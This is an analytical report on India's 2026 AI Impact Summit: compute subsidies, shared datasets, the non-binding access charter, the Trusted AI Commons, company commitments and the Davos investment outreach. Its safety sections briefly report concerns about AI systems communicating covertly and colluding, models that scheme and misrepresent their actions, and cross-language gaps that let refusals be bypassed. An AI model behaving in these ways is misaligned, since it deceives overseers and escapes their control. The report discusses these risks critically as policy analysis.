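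For *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh (2026) interviewed people in the industry who described obstacles other than price. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, said a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to adapt models, and that start-ups wanted predictable access more than cheaper chips. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said many of the GPUs were better suited to running models than to training the most advanced ones. He also recalled breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer for AI.

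Subbarao and Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY disagreed about who should get computing power first. Subbarao wanted researchers working on Indian languages and safety to receive a basic allowance with little paperwork, because first come, first served favours institutions that are good at writing proposals. Balaji wanted to concentrate the chips on a few strong teams, since large models need many at once. India can do both while chips stand idle, and Subbarao's allowance would cost little.

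The plan to add more GPUs has to be judged against this low demand. On 17 February, Vaishnaw announced 20,000 more, expected "in the coming weeks" according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). A press report republished by LexisNexis (2026) gave one week for placing the order and six months for deploying the chips. But in October the ministry was still running a bidding round, for only 10,000 GPUs. It is unclear whether these were half of the promised 20,000 or a replacement for them.

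The ministry had also changed the terms so that it would buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to users. If that means every hour of those five years, the government would be paying for 438 million GPU-hours. At the two prices the official gave as examples, 57 rupees an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 and 168 for an AMD MI300X, the bill would be between 25 and 74 billion rupees. The entire IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years. The new terms would help suppliers attract investors, but taxpayers would pay for idle chips.

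### Shared datasets and models

India's other main resource is AIKosh, a national website for datasets and AI models. In February 2026 it had 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau. By December 2025, 11,000 people had registered and downloaded 26,000 files. This is low usage for a country of 1.4 billion people, although one good dataset can contribute to a model that millions use.

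Sahdev argues that the government should be spending its money on data instead of computing power. Citing an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, he puts compute subsidies at over 40 per cent of the mission's budget. He expects competition to make computing cheaper anyway, but thinks nobody else will collect data in India's many languages. Subbarao agreed that data was neglected, telling Singh that 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if there is too little text to train on.

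The government can reply that a start-up can't wait several years for prices to fall. Sarvam needed thousands of GPUs in 2025, and without them it could not have used better data either. This is a good reason to buy the first few thousand GPUs, but a much weaker one to buy another 10,000 when suppliers are looking for customers abroad. Some of that money would probably do more good if spent on recording and transcribing Indian languages.

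Access to data is also limited, partly because some of it is personal. A hospital's records would be valuable for training a diagnostic model, but the hospital can't simply upload them to AIKosh. At a summit session on compute, Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest AI organisation Current AI, called it "a complete tragedy" that there had been so little progress in sharing personal data safely (Digital Watch, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*, 2026).

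### The charter and MAITRI

The working group's main text was the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. The leaders' declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, describes it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to basic AI resources, support innovation that suits local needs, and strengthen resilient AI ecosystems. The declaration includes no funding for it.

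Ninety countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development endorsed the declaration, but the leaders only took note of the charter. Singh and Garg overstate the charter's status when they describe it as a collective commitment adopted in the declaration.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, perhaps because its wording was weak. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), summarising a Politico article from the day before the summit, said both might resist India's language on democratising AI. They had little reason to refuse, because taking note of a voluntary charter did not oblige them to share anything.

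The group's practical proposal was a platform called MAITRI (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), from the Hindi word for friendship. Saurabh Garg, the group's chair, told the session on compute that countries could adopt and adapt the platform, choosing which computing resources, datasets and open models to share under their own laws. He hoped it would lower the cost of finding spare capacity and keep existing machines busier. This is a sensible aim for a country with idle GPUs, but matching users with machines still depends on someone offering them.

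In May, Garg said the real work was only beginning. There is no public sign that MAITRI had given any researcher abroad computing time by late 2026. India joined Kenya and Italy in a project that demonstrated voice AI for farming and finance in Nairobi in May, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi (2026). The tools work offline, which suits places with poor connections. However, the project grew out of an AI hub led by Italy and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), not the charter.

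### No money for other countries

The most serious objection to the charter is its lack of funding, because affordable computing was one of the main things other developing countries wanted from India. In Open Magazine's *Could Bhashini AI Be India’s Big Global Moment?*, a UNDP official listed affordable computing alongside reliable datasets for these countries' own languages. India's subsidised GPUs do not meet this need, since applicants must log in with an Indian digital identity. Under the October plan, foreign customers could rent the same chips, but at the full commercial price.

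India could have afforded a modest offer of computing power. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, estimated at the summit that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. India's 38,000 GPUs could supply 2.5 million hours in less than three days. At 150 rupees an hour, this would cost 375 million rupees, or about $4 million. Her estimate may count only projects that are ready to start, and she expected the need to grow, but even a small first contribution could be useful.

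Shaun Seow, head of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, doubted that countries could easily share computers over long distances. He cited delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds between countries such as India and Indonesia, and laws that require data to stay within a country. The delay matters for a voice assistant that must answer immediately, but hardly at all for a training job that runs for a week. Data laws are a harder problem, although they would not stop a researcher from training on public text.

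Gitau was negotiating with Italy and UNDP for 1.5 million GPU-hours, and Britain announced support for a public-sector AI computing cluster at the University of Cape Town, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*.

Garg answered that most countries want "agency in AI" as well as access to it, and that agency requires skills, institutions and models that fit local needs. He also thought that small, specialised models might eventually reduce the amount of compute needed. Both points are reasonable, but people learn to build models by building them, which requires some computing time now.

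### Imported chips and foreign data centres

India's cheap compute also depends on imported hardware. MeitY acknowledges in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan. The scheme uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, which makes India less dependent on any one company. But all five are American, so a change in US export rules could affect them all at once.

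The government's long-term response is to make chips in India. By August 2026 it had approved 12 semiconductor projects, three of which had begun commercial production. These projects will not replace imported GPUs soon. India does not expect to make 7-nanometre chips before 2030, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, already uses a more advanced process.

Critics also object that India is hosting other countries' computers instead of building its own capacity. The Press Information Bureau's document on democratising AI listed Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon data centre in Maharashtra. At the session on compute, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, said that talk of "AI diffusion" reminded him of trickle-down economics. He said the conversation sometimes fell flat when he asked who would benefit from the new data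 centres.

The case for foreign investment is that India has about 3 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity but nearly 20 per cent of its data, and it can't pay for the missing capacity from public funds. New data centres bring technical jobs, as well as power lines and network connections that Indian companies can also use. But living near Google's servers in Visakhapatnam doesn't make computing cheaper for a student. The government could change that by asking foreign companies to reserve some GPU-hours for the public scheme in return for land, power or tax concessions.

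## Safe AI in the preparations

As access to AI widens, more hospitals, schools and government offices use it, and somebody has to check that it works there. Indian officials concentrated on harms already familiar in India, such as deepfakes and biased decisions, and gave less attention to the dangers of frontier AI. The Safe and Trusted AI working group produced a guidance note, which 22 countries endorsed, and a plan for a shared collection of safety tests. In June 2026 the collection had still not opened and lacked money for development.

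### What "safe" meant in India's guidelines

The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh et al., 2025), published in November 2025, give the fullest official account of the risks. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the summit's safety group, also chaired the committee that wrote them. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission and Debjani Ghosh, chair of the economic growth group, were members. The government had received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft.

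The committee sorted the risks of AI into six kinds.

| Kind of risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes; tampering with a model's training data |
| Bias and discrimination | Someone loses a job opportunity because of inaccurate data |
| Lack of transparency | A developer uses personal data without consent |
| Systemic risk | A few companies control the market, or a political crisis interrupts supplies |
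| Loss of control | AI systems disrupt public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation, cyberattacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons |

The committee also wanted special protection for children, whom recommendation systems can harm by prioritizing engagement over well-being, and for women, who suffer most from sexual deepfakes. It addressed local languages and cultures mainly by asking for standard test datasets that represent India. Without these, developers cannot tell whether a system treats Indians fairly. For example, a model that is reliable in English may give a Santali speaker bad medical advice.

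The committee took loss of control more seriously than the summit's critics might expect. It warned that AI systems could develop covert ways of communicating and worsen security problems by working together. It proposed human approval of critical decisions, audit trails, and automatic cut-outs in areas like high-speed trading, where people react too slowly. These measures suit a bank or a power company that uses AI, but they would do little about a dangerous model still inside an American laboratory, because the committee preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

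### Existing laws and techno-legal tools

The committee saw no need for a separate AI law yet. Indian law already covers people who use deepfakes to impersonate others, or train models on personal data without consent. But the committee wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law. For instance, India restricts prenatal testing to prevent sex-selective abortion, and AI that reads medical scans could be used to evade those restrictions.

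For many other risks, the committee preferred voluntary standards, some of which could become compulsory later. It also proposed a national database where companies could report incidents without fear of penalties. One of its seven principles was "Innovation over Restraint", meaning that, all else being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution.

The government was less patient with deepfakes, which Vaishnaw had discussed with technology companies in Davos in January. On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, it announced rules that require takedowns within three hours, according to the consultancy DGA Group's note *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). The rules are binding, unlike anything the summit adopted on safety.

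India's most distinctive idea was the techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into the design of a computer system so that the system enforces them automatically. The committee's example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which India first used in finance. Companies can share a customer's data only with the customer's consent, which takes the form of a digital token. A version for AI would apply the same idea to training data. A hospital could then let a developer train a diagnostic model on the records of patients who had agreed, with technical privacy protections and an audit trail.

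The committee acknowledged that privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some tests and that DEPA has little influence on what happens after training. A diagnostic model trained only on properly obtained records could still miss more tumours in women than in men. The committee therefore also wanted audits for bias and specific rules for sensitive sectors. Ravindran said in his June interview with Nidhi Singh (published as Singh and Ravindran) that India still needed self-regulation and incident reports because the technology "is not there yet".

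### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In January 2025, Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which was meant to provide technical expertise. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes its "hub and spoke" design. The IndiaAI Mission runs the hub, and universities, research institutes and companies join as spokes by taking on individual projects. The mission had already selected eight projects on responsible AI and was inviting proposals for more, on subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated content, stress tests and deepfake detection.

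The governance committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. The institute would advise the government, while sector regulators would enforce the law.

This design is quicker and cheaper to set up than a large laboratory, because experts can stay where they already work. It is probably less suited to continuously testing frontier models, which needs a permanent team and close cooperation with the companies that build them. The committee also asked the government to give the institute adequate resources, which suggests the institute did not yet have them.

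### From Chennai to New Delhi

The summit's safety group developed its proposals at a conclave in Chennai on 10 and 11 December 2025, hosted by the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras. Mohammad Safirulla, a director of the IndiaAI Mission, said the group's discussions there would contribute to the leaders' declaration (IIT Madras, 2025).

CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), the programme for the second day, separated public debate from the working group's discussions. In the morning, an open panel was to discuss an "AI Safety Commons" while about 20 people discussed governance guidelines in a closed meeting. The two sessions were to swap subjects after lunch. Companies were not members of the working group, but the provisional list of panellists included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, Infosys and Wipro. It also included someone from Britain's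 AI Security Institute, but nobody listed as representing India's own institute.

The subjects of the two closed meetings became the group's two outputs in February. According to the consultancy DGA Group, one of them, the AI Safety Commons, was renamed the Trusted AI Commons during negotiations, apparently because of outside pressure. DGA Group does not identify who applied the pressure. The planned contents hardly changed, so the objection was probably to the word "safety" and not to the project.

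### The Trusted AI Commons

Ravindran gave two reasons for creating the Commons: developers don't understand well enough what safety means in the Global South, and they lack the tools and datasets to test AI systems for use there. The Commons is supposed to bring together existing resources. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, lists benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias, and tools for "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). India would host a small secretariat, an informal steering group would meet twice a year, and volunteers would contribute material.

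Governments could choose what they needed and adapt it to their own laws. For example, CPPR says officials in Nigeria or Tanzania could use a shared benchmark to check the fairness of an AI system their government wants to buy. This would help a ministry that cannot afford to develop its own tests, though it would still need someone able to run the benchmark.

The main weakness of the Commons is that, according to Ravindran, the group had not received enough funding for it to do development work. For now it can only collect other people's tools and make them easier to find. That doesn't solve the problem he started with, since a test of medical advice in Hausa has to exist before anyone can share it. He hoped the collection would show where the gaps were and that research money would follow.

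The project has influential supporters. Ravindran said Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all liked the idea, and any of them could easily pay for some of the missing tests. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to feature the Commons' resources in its collections. Swissnex, the Swiss network for science and innovation abroad, said Switzerland, the next summit host, also supported the project.

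The Commons was not yet open to the public when the summit ended. Four months later, Ravindran said his team had begun gathering material and that an announcement would come "soon". It is unclear whether the Commons opened in the second half of 2026. The Global AI Impact Commons, by contrast, had opened at the summit.

Researchers may fill some of the gaps through another project. Fifteen institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched a Global South network for trustworthy AI at the summit, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), a review by the consultancy The Asia Group. Ravindran, who is involved, described it as an unofficial result with the IndiaAI Mission's blessing but no government backing.

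### The guidance note and its 22 endorsements

The guidance note on AI governance was easier to finish because it needs no budget or staff. It identifies the questions a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each government. The group covered regulation as well as ways to help people use AI, such as training and access to computing power. Ravindran sees India's guidelines as an example of how a country could turn the note into a national policy.

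A ministry writing its first AI policy could use the note as a checklist, but it is less useful to a country that already has a policy.

Accounts differ on what the 22 countries endorsed. Singh and Ravindran say it was the guidance note, as does Kulkarni (2026) in *From Dialogue to Deployment*, an article in the Indian nationalist weekly *Organiser*. CPPR reports that 22 countries and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, endorsed the Trusted AI Commons. It names Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and the United Kingdom among them and says the United States was absent. The same countries may have supported both documents, or CPPR may have confused the two. In either case, 22 is only about a quarter of the 90 countries that endorsed the leaders' declaration.

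### What the AI companies promised

On 19 February, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by 13 companies. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket. All four Indian companies had met Modi on 8 January.

The companies promised to study how people use their AI and to publish anonymous, combined statistics by the next summit. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed*, this was meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also promised to improve tests of how their models perform in different languages and cultures, and to work with local organisations on tests for languages with little data. They are expected to report progress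 through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

The promise on languages is more clearly connected to safety. A model that refuses to help with a crime when asked in English might help when asked in Tamil, and developers will not know unless they test it in both languages. Ravindran argued that the statistics matter for safety too, because governments need to know where AI is taking over people's work before it is ready to act alone. But figures on how often hospitals use AI would not show how often it gives them wrong answers.

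These promises required less of companies than the Seoul safety commitments had. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for TIME, Perrigo (2026) noted that the New Delhi text did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks.

Ravindran said that two companies "declined to sign", which sidetracked the process. He did not name them or give their reasons, and their identities do not appear to be public. The list of signatories is not enough to identify them, since a company missing from it may have refused, may not have been invited, or may be one of the two signatories that The Asia Group leaves out. The refusals are surprising because the commitments were voluntary and, in Ravindran's word, "lightweight".

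### Whether the summit sidelined safety

An essay in the Carnegie India collection introduced by Nidhi Singh counts 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley Park summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. The New Delhi declaration uses the phrase "secure and trusted AI" instead, in line with the move away from safety that Krishnan had described before the summit.

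India's defenders often argue that it replaced distant dangers with immediate ones, which fairly describes the November guidelines but not the declaration. The declaration text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs does not contain the words "deepfake", "bias", "privacy" or "risk". In it, the leaders called for a better understanding of "potential security aspects" and supported voluntary measures by industry.

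As with the charter on access, weak wording made the declaration easier to sign. The US delegation told the summit that it would "totally reject global governance of AI", but it could still endorse the declaration, which didn't propose any global governance. Britain had refused to sign the Paris text partly because it did too little about national security. It signed the New Delhi declaration, although that did little more than recognise that security is important.

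The summit also made little use of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report originated at the Bletchley summit, and its second edition appeared in early February 2026. The United States did not back it, and the leaders' declaration does not mention it. Ravindran recommended the report in his June interview but preferred the previous edition, saying he disagreed with many things in the current one without specifying them.

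Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control urgently "in the corridors" but that none of these topics reached the official outcome. The declaration omits all three, but IndiaAI lists a document on child safety among the summit's results. DGA Group found that side events covered loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, while political and company leaders largely avoided these topics in their main public discussions.

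Some people sympathetic to the summit's aims shared part of this concern. In Carnegie India's *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, the president of the Carnegie Endowment argued that people still did not take loss of control seriously enough. He cited early evidence of models that scheme and misrepresent what they are doing, but did not want AI development to slow down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told *Fortune* that any commitments were "a good sign" and that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

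Ravindran replied that safety looks different in a country where AI could provide basic health care and education to people who lack them. He thought that opening a summit there with a "0.0001 percent existential risk" would have been the wrong approach. He wanted countries to encourage the use of AI and work out safeguards as they went. He also defined safety broadly, to include job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots, and considered AI's effects on human relationships a neglected risk.

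He added that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's introduction to the interview omits "access" and adds "trust", which makes his claim sound stronger than it was. The figure appears to be his own estimate, as he gave no breakdown of the programme.

Ravindran's figure of 60 per cent depends heavily on the definition of safety, as a rough calculation shows. DGA Group counted more than 500 sessions, so 60 per cent would be at least 300. If the organisers had divided 500 sessions equally among the seven themes, about 70 would have been on Safe and Trusted AI. Adding the two themes most concerned with access would bring the total to about 215, or 43 per cent, and sessions on international cooperation could make up the rest. The real division may have been quite different, but the figure could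 be correct even if safety was the main subject of only one session in seven.

His argument about priorities is stronger than his statistic, but events soon after the summit weakened it. By June, as Singh pointed out in the interview, AI models could find software flaws on their own and exploit them in several steps. Ravindran admitted that people had not expected this. He thought defenders could use the same models to fix software first, but India would have to rely on foreign models because its own developers had concentrated on other uses. Such attacks can hit an Indian hospital whether or not India builds frontier AI, so they also threaten the public services he wanted AI to improve.

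## Ashwini Vaishnaw's outreach to technology companies in Davos

Besides help against cyberattacks, India wanted foreign technology companies to build data centres in the country and send their leaders to the summit. In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went to the World Economic Forum in Davos to ask for both. Published accounts of his meetings mention one chief executive's promise to attend but no new investment. Most of the money he cited came from pledges made in 2025.

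Vaishnaw is also minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, so his talks with companies could also cover trains and fake videos. The forum's annual meeting in Davos ran from 19 to 23 January, four weeks before the summit. It drew nearly 3,000 people from over 130 countries, according to The Tribune's *Ashwini Vaishnaw meets IBM and Meta Chiefs at Davos*. NDTV's *Vaishnaw, Fadnavis, And More* listed two other Indian cabinet ministers, five heads of state governments and over 100 Indian chief executives among those expected. AI was already a main subject there. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had compared AI chips to nuclear weapons.

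### The case for smaller models

On 20 January, Vaishnaw joined a panel called "AI Power Play, No Referees", on what the World Economic Forum (2026) described as "a race without rules or referees". Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, moderated. The other speakers were Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and Khalid Al-Falih, Saudi Arabia's investment minister.

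Vaishnaw divided AI into five layers (applications, models, chips, infrastructure and energy) and said India was making good progress on all of them, but he expected the returns to come mainly from applications. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), he said India would "probably be the biggest supplier" of services in which the supplier studies how a business works and then uses AI to make it more efficient.

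In his view, models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could do 95 per cent of this work. A 50-billion-parameter model could run on one GPU, and a 30-billion-parameter model could do 80 per cent of the work without any. He concluded that owning a very large model gives a country little power over others, because India could carry on with its own models if someone switched the large one off. He added that the companies building the largest models might go bankrupt.

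The hardware claim is roughly right. A 50-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 50 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia H100. At two bytes per parameter, which is more precise, it does not fit. An ordinary processor can run a 30-billion-parameter model slowly, or faster if the model uses only some of its parameters at a time, as BharatGen's Param2 does. But one chip can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a national service would still need many chips.

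Vaishnaw gave no source for the 95 per cent, and the remaining 5 per cent could include some of the most valuable work, such as software development, which matters to India's large IT services industry. Even Sarvam's larger model, twice the size he thought sufficient, was worse at fixing software than more expensive models. His account of India's plans also varied. Chakravorty reports in *India to See Up To $150 Bn AI Infrastructure Investments in 2026* that Vaishnaw said in Davos that India's 12 foundation models would each have between 50 and 120 billion parameters. Several of the approved plans were for much smaller models, and BharatGen's was for a much larger one.

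Vaishnaw had a stronger case when he argued that AI brings economic returns only when people use it. Georgieva, who heads the IMF, made the same point. The IMF had used AI to cut its translation and interpretation staff from 200 to 50, and its research analysts did more and better work with it. Similar cuts elsewhere could threaten Indian companies that do office work for foreign clients.

Smith said that 25 per cent of people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14 per cent in the Global South, and that the gap was growing. He recommended that governments spend on skills first, because training costs less than data centres and creates customers for the companies that build data centres. This advice suits Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing, but it also supports Vaishnaw's emphasis on adoption.

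### Who put India in the second group

Georgieva had sorted countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. Bremmer then told Vaishnaw that India was "clearly in the second grouping", and Vaishnaw replied that it was "clearly in the first". Vaishnaw treated the lower placing as the IMF's. Public broadcaster News On AIR's *World looks at India as a key driver of global innovation* (2026) likewise attributed the remark he rejected to the IMF chief. NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026) correctly attributed it to Bremmer.

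Georgieva had in fact mentioned India among the stronger emerging economies. When Al-Falih also claimed a place in the first group, she accepted both claims and said she had not put either country in the second group. Bremmer joked that everyone would now be in the first group, and she replied, "I'm not gonna go that far." The ministry still published the exchange under the title *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026).

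Georgieva's three groups were an informal gloss on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies. The index combines four equally weighted areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Within each area, the IMF converts every indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and takes the average:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

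Many of the indicators are measured per person or as shares, such as internet users per 100 inhabitants. Some, including fixed telephone lines and postal reliability, are only loosely related to AI. IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India* gives India a score of 0.49 and 72nd place. China is 31st at 0.63, and Singapore scores 0.80. These figures use data as of 2023. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* note also warns against using the index for rankings, because it relies partly on people's perceptions.

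Vaishnaw preferred Stanford University's rankings, which he said placed India third for AI penetration and preparedness and second for talent. The third place matches India's overall ranking in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, though he may have taken the other claims from separate Stanford figures. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the tool's data through 2024. According to AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the tool combines 23 indicators covering research, talent, the economy, infrastructure, policy, responsible AI and public opinion. A panel of experts chose the weights in the 2024 version, and users can set their own.

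India had risen from seventh place in a year, but Stanford had also cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, so some of the rise may reflect the new method. The scores only partly support Vaishnaw's claim. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub After US and China* puts the United States at 78.60, China at 36.95, India at 21.59 and South Korea at 17.24. India was much closer to South Korea than to China, so it looks more like the leader of a second group than a member of the first.

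The ranking he chose also fits poorly with his argument. He said that spreading AI through the economy mattered more than inventing it, yet the IMF index, on which India does poorly, is designed to measure readiness for adoption. India's research and large talent pool raise its score on Stanford's tool, but they do not show that a clinic in Bihar can use AI.

### The meetings and what each side wanted

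Between them, the ministry's statements and press reports name the following meetings.

| Company and representative | Main subject | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: Thomas Kurian, chief executive | Data centre in Visakhapatnam; Indian start-ups | Restated an existing $15 billion commitment |
| IBM: Arvind Krishna, chief executive | Advanced chips (7 and 2 nanometres); training chip specialists | General promise of collaboration |
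| Meta: Joel Kaplan, head of global affairs | Protecting users from deepfakes | Briefing on Meta's existing efforts |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, chief executive | India's role in AI | Hassabis confirmed he would attend the summit |
| OpenAI: Chris Lehane, head of global affairs | India's role in AI | Invitation to the summit |
| Temasek, Singapore's state investor: Teo Chee Hean, chairman | Infrastructure and deep-tech start-ups | Interest in expanding |
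| Honeywell | Railway modernisation | Interest in more manufacturing in India |
| Maersk | Ports, railways and materials for chipmaking | Continuing discussions |

India wanted leaders at the summit, money for infrastructure and help with deepfakes. Vaishnaw also asked companies to help universities design courses, so that graduates would have the skills employers needed.

The companies said less in public about what they wanted. By Vaishnaw's account in Storyboard18, they valued India's engineers, its role in supplying AI services worldwide and its chip designers, who already work on products for Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD. India also offered a huge number of potential users and places to build data centres. Smith told the panel that American communities had blocked $98 billion of private investment in data centres in a single quarter of 2025, mainly because they worried about electricity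 bills, water and jobs. A government that welcomed data centres would have been attractive to companies facing such opposition.

An Indian columnist in the audience also raised the issue of trust, recalling that an Indian company had lost its digital services "within seconds" and asking about the use of technology as a weapon. Smith answered that governments should agree not to cut off one another's technology. He said Microsoft was working with countries such as India to guarantee supply, which would also involve more local control and local partners. Vaishnaw's claim that India could manage without the largest models may have been useful in bargaining, since he was also inviting their makers to New Delhi.

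### How $70 billion became $200 billion

Vaishnaw announced in Davos that India had secured $70 billion of investment in AI infrastructure and would probably get another $50–80 billion within 12 months. News On AIR called the first sum "confirmed". Chakravorty lists the commitments behind it as $15 billion from Google, over $20 billion from Microsoft and $35 billion from Amazon. These three account for the full $70 billion, and all had been announced the previous year.

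The total grew over the next month:

| Date in 2026 | Vaishnaw's figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 January | $70 billion, plus $50–80 billion | Committed, plus likely within 12 months |
| 30 January | Nearly $70 billion, possibly double | Already under way, with the increase possible by the summit's end |
| 17 February | Up to $200 billion | Hoped for over the next few years |
| During the summit | More than $200 billion | Expected over two years |

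The third row comes from *India cobbles together $200 billion-plus for data-center investment* (Roy, 2026), which includes the older Google, Microsoft and Amazon pledges in the total. It puts Microsoft's latest pledge at $17.5 billion, which brings the three companies' pledges to $67.5 billion, about a third of the $200 billion. Amazon's pledge also covered expanding its business in India generally, with a particular focus on AI, so counting all of it as AI infrastructure overstates the amount.

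Rozana Spokesman's *Global South's First AI Mega-Summit* reported the January forecast that the sum could double. By the summit it had nearly tripled, but only because Vaishnaw now included investment he hoped for. Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* (2026) called the figure an expectation and not "a single cheque being signed today". The $200 billion often described as investment announced at the summit therefore includes old pledges and hoped-for investment. Even the firmest pledges ran for several years, Google's for five and Amazon's until 2030, so little of the money could have reached India in 2026.

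The smaller companies' plans were vaguer still. The news agency ANI (2026) reported that Honeywell was "keen to expand" and that Temasek "conveyed interest", but gave no amounts or dates. Vaishnaw said that practically every company he had met was "optimistic about India". According to AI Spectrum India (2026), he had promised that investment announcements would come at the summit, so companies may have been waiting until February to announce their plans.

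### Who came to New Delhi

Vaishnaw's outreach succeeded most clearly with Hassabis, who wrote on X that he looked forward to continuing the conversation at the summit, according to ANI's *Look forward to continuing our conversation at Summit* (2026). Tathya's *Vaishnaw On AI Push* reports that Vaishnaw formally invited both Hassabis and Lehane.

Shortly before the opening, ETV Bharat's *India AI Summit 2026* listed Hassabis, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, and Bill Gates among the expected guests. Altman and Amodei appeared on stage with Modi on 19 February but did not hold hands when other leaders did, which Axios (2026) took as a sign of the rivalry between their companies. Pichai spoke the next day, according to Digital India. Huang and Gates withdrew, Gates hours before his scheduled speech.

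Vaishnaw's outreach in Davos probably had a small effect on this guest list. Lehane may have encouraged Altman to come, but the reports of his meeting do not mention a promise on Altman's behalf. Amodei came, although the published accounts do not mention a meeting between him and Vaishnaw in Davos. The heads of large AI companies had their own good reasons to visit a country with so many potential customers, especially once their rivals had agreed to go.

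### Which deals came from Davos

Axios reported several company announcements at the summit. Some of them could plausibly be linked to Vaishnaw's outreach in Davos, but there is no direct evidence that any were.

Google DeepMind's partnership with Indian government agencies on science and education is the most likely to have resulted from the Davos outreach. The government was a partner, and Hassabis had discussed AI's benefits with Vaishnaw a month earlier. But Hassabis's public message mentioned no project, and officials could have been negotiating one for much longer.

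OpenAI started a "sovereign AI" programme for India with the Tata Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates, and announced partnerships with leading universities. The university partnerships fit Vaishnaw's appeal for help with training. The programme's name also addresses the fear that a foreign supplier could switch off its services, though the name alone does not rule that out. The reports of Lehane's meeting mention neither Tata nor the universities.

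Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced fibre-optic cables connecting India with the United States and other places. The cables complement the Visakhapatnam data centre, which needs fast international connections to serve customers abroad. Google had announced the data centre in October 2025, so it had decided on its main investment well before Kurian met Vaishnaw.

None of Vaishnaw's published meetings in Davos was with Nvidia. The company still announced work with Indian infrastructure providers, manufacturers and venture capital firms, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not in New Delhi. A chief executive's attendance brings a summit publicity, but it is a poor measure of whether the company will invest.

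By the time of the summit, the government had announced a long-term tax holiday for data centres, according to Roy. This may have mattered more than any conversation, because lower taxes give companies a stronger reason to spend billions over several years than a friendly meeting does.

### Deepfakes after the meeting with Meta

India got less than it wanted from the talks with Meta. Kaplan explained what the company was already doing to protect users, and three weeks later the government announced its binding rules on quick takedowns.

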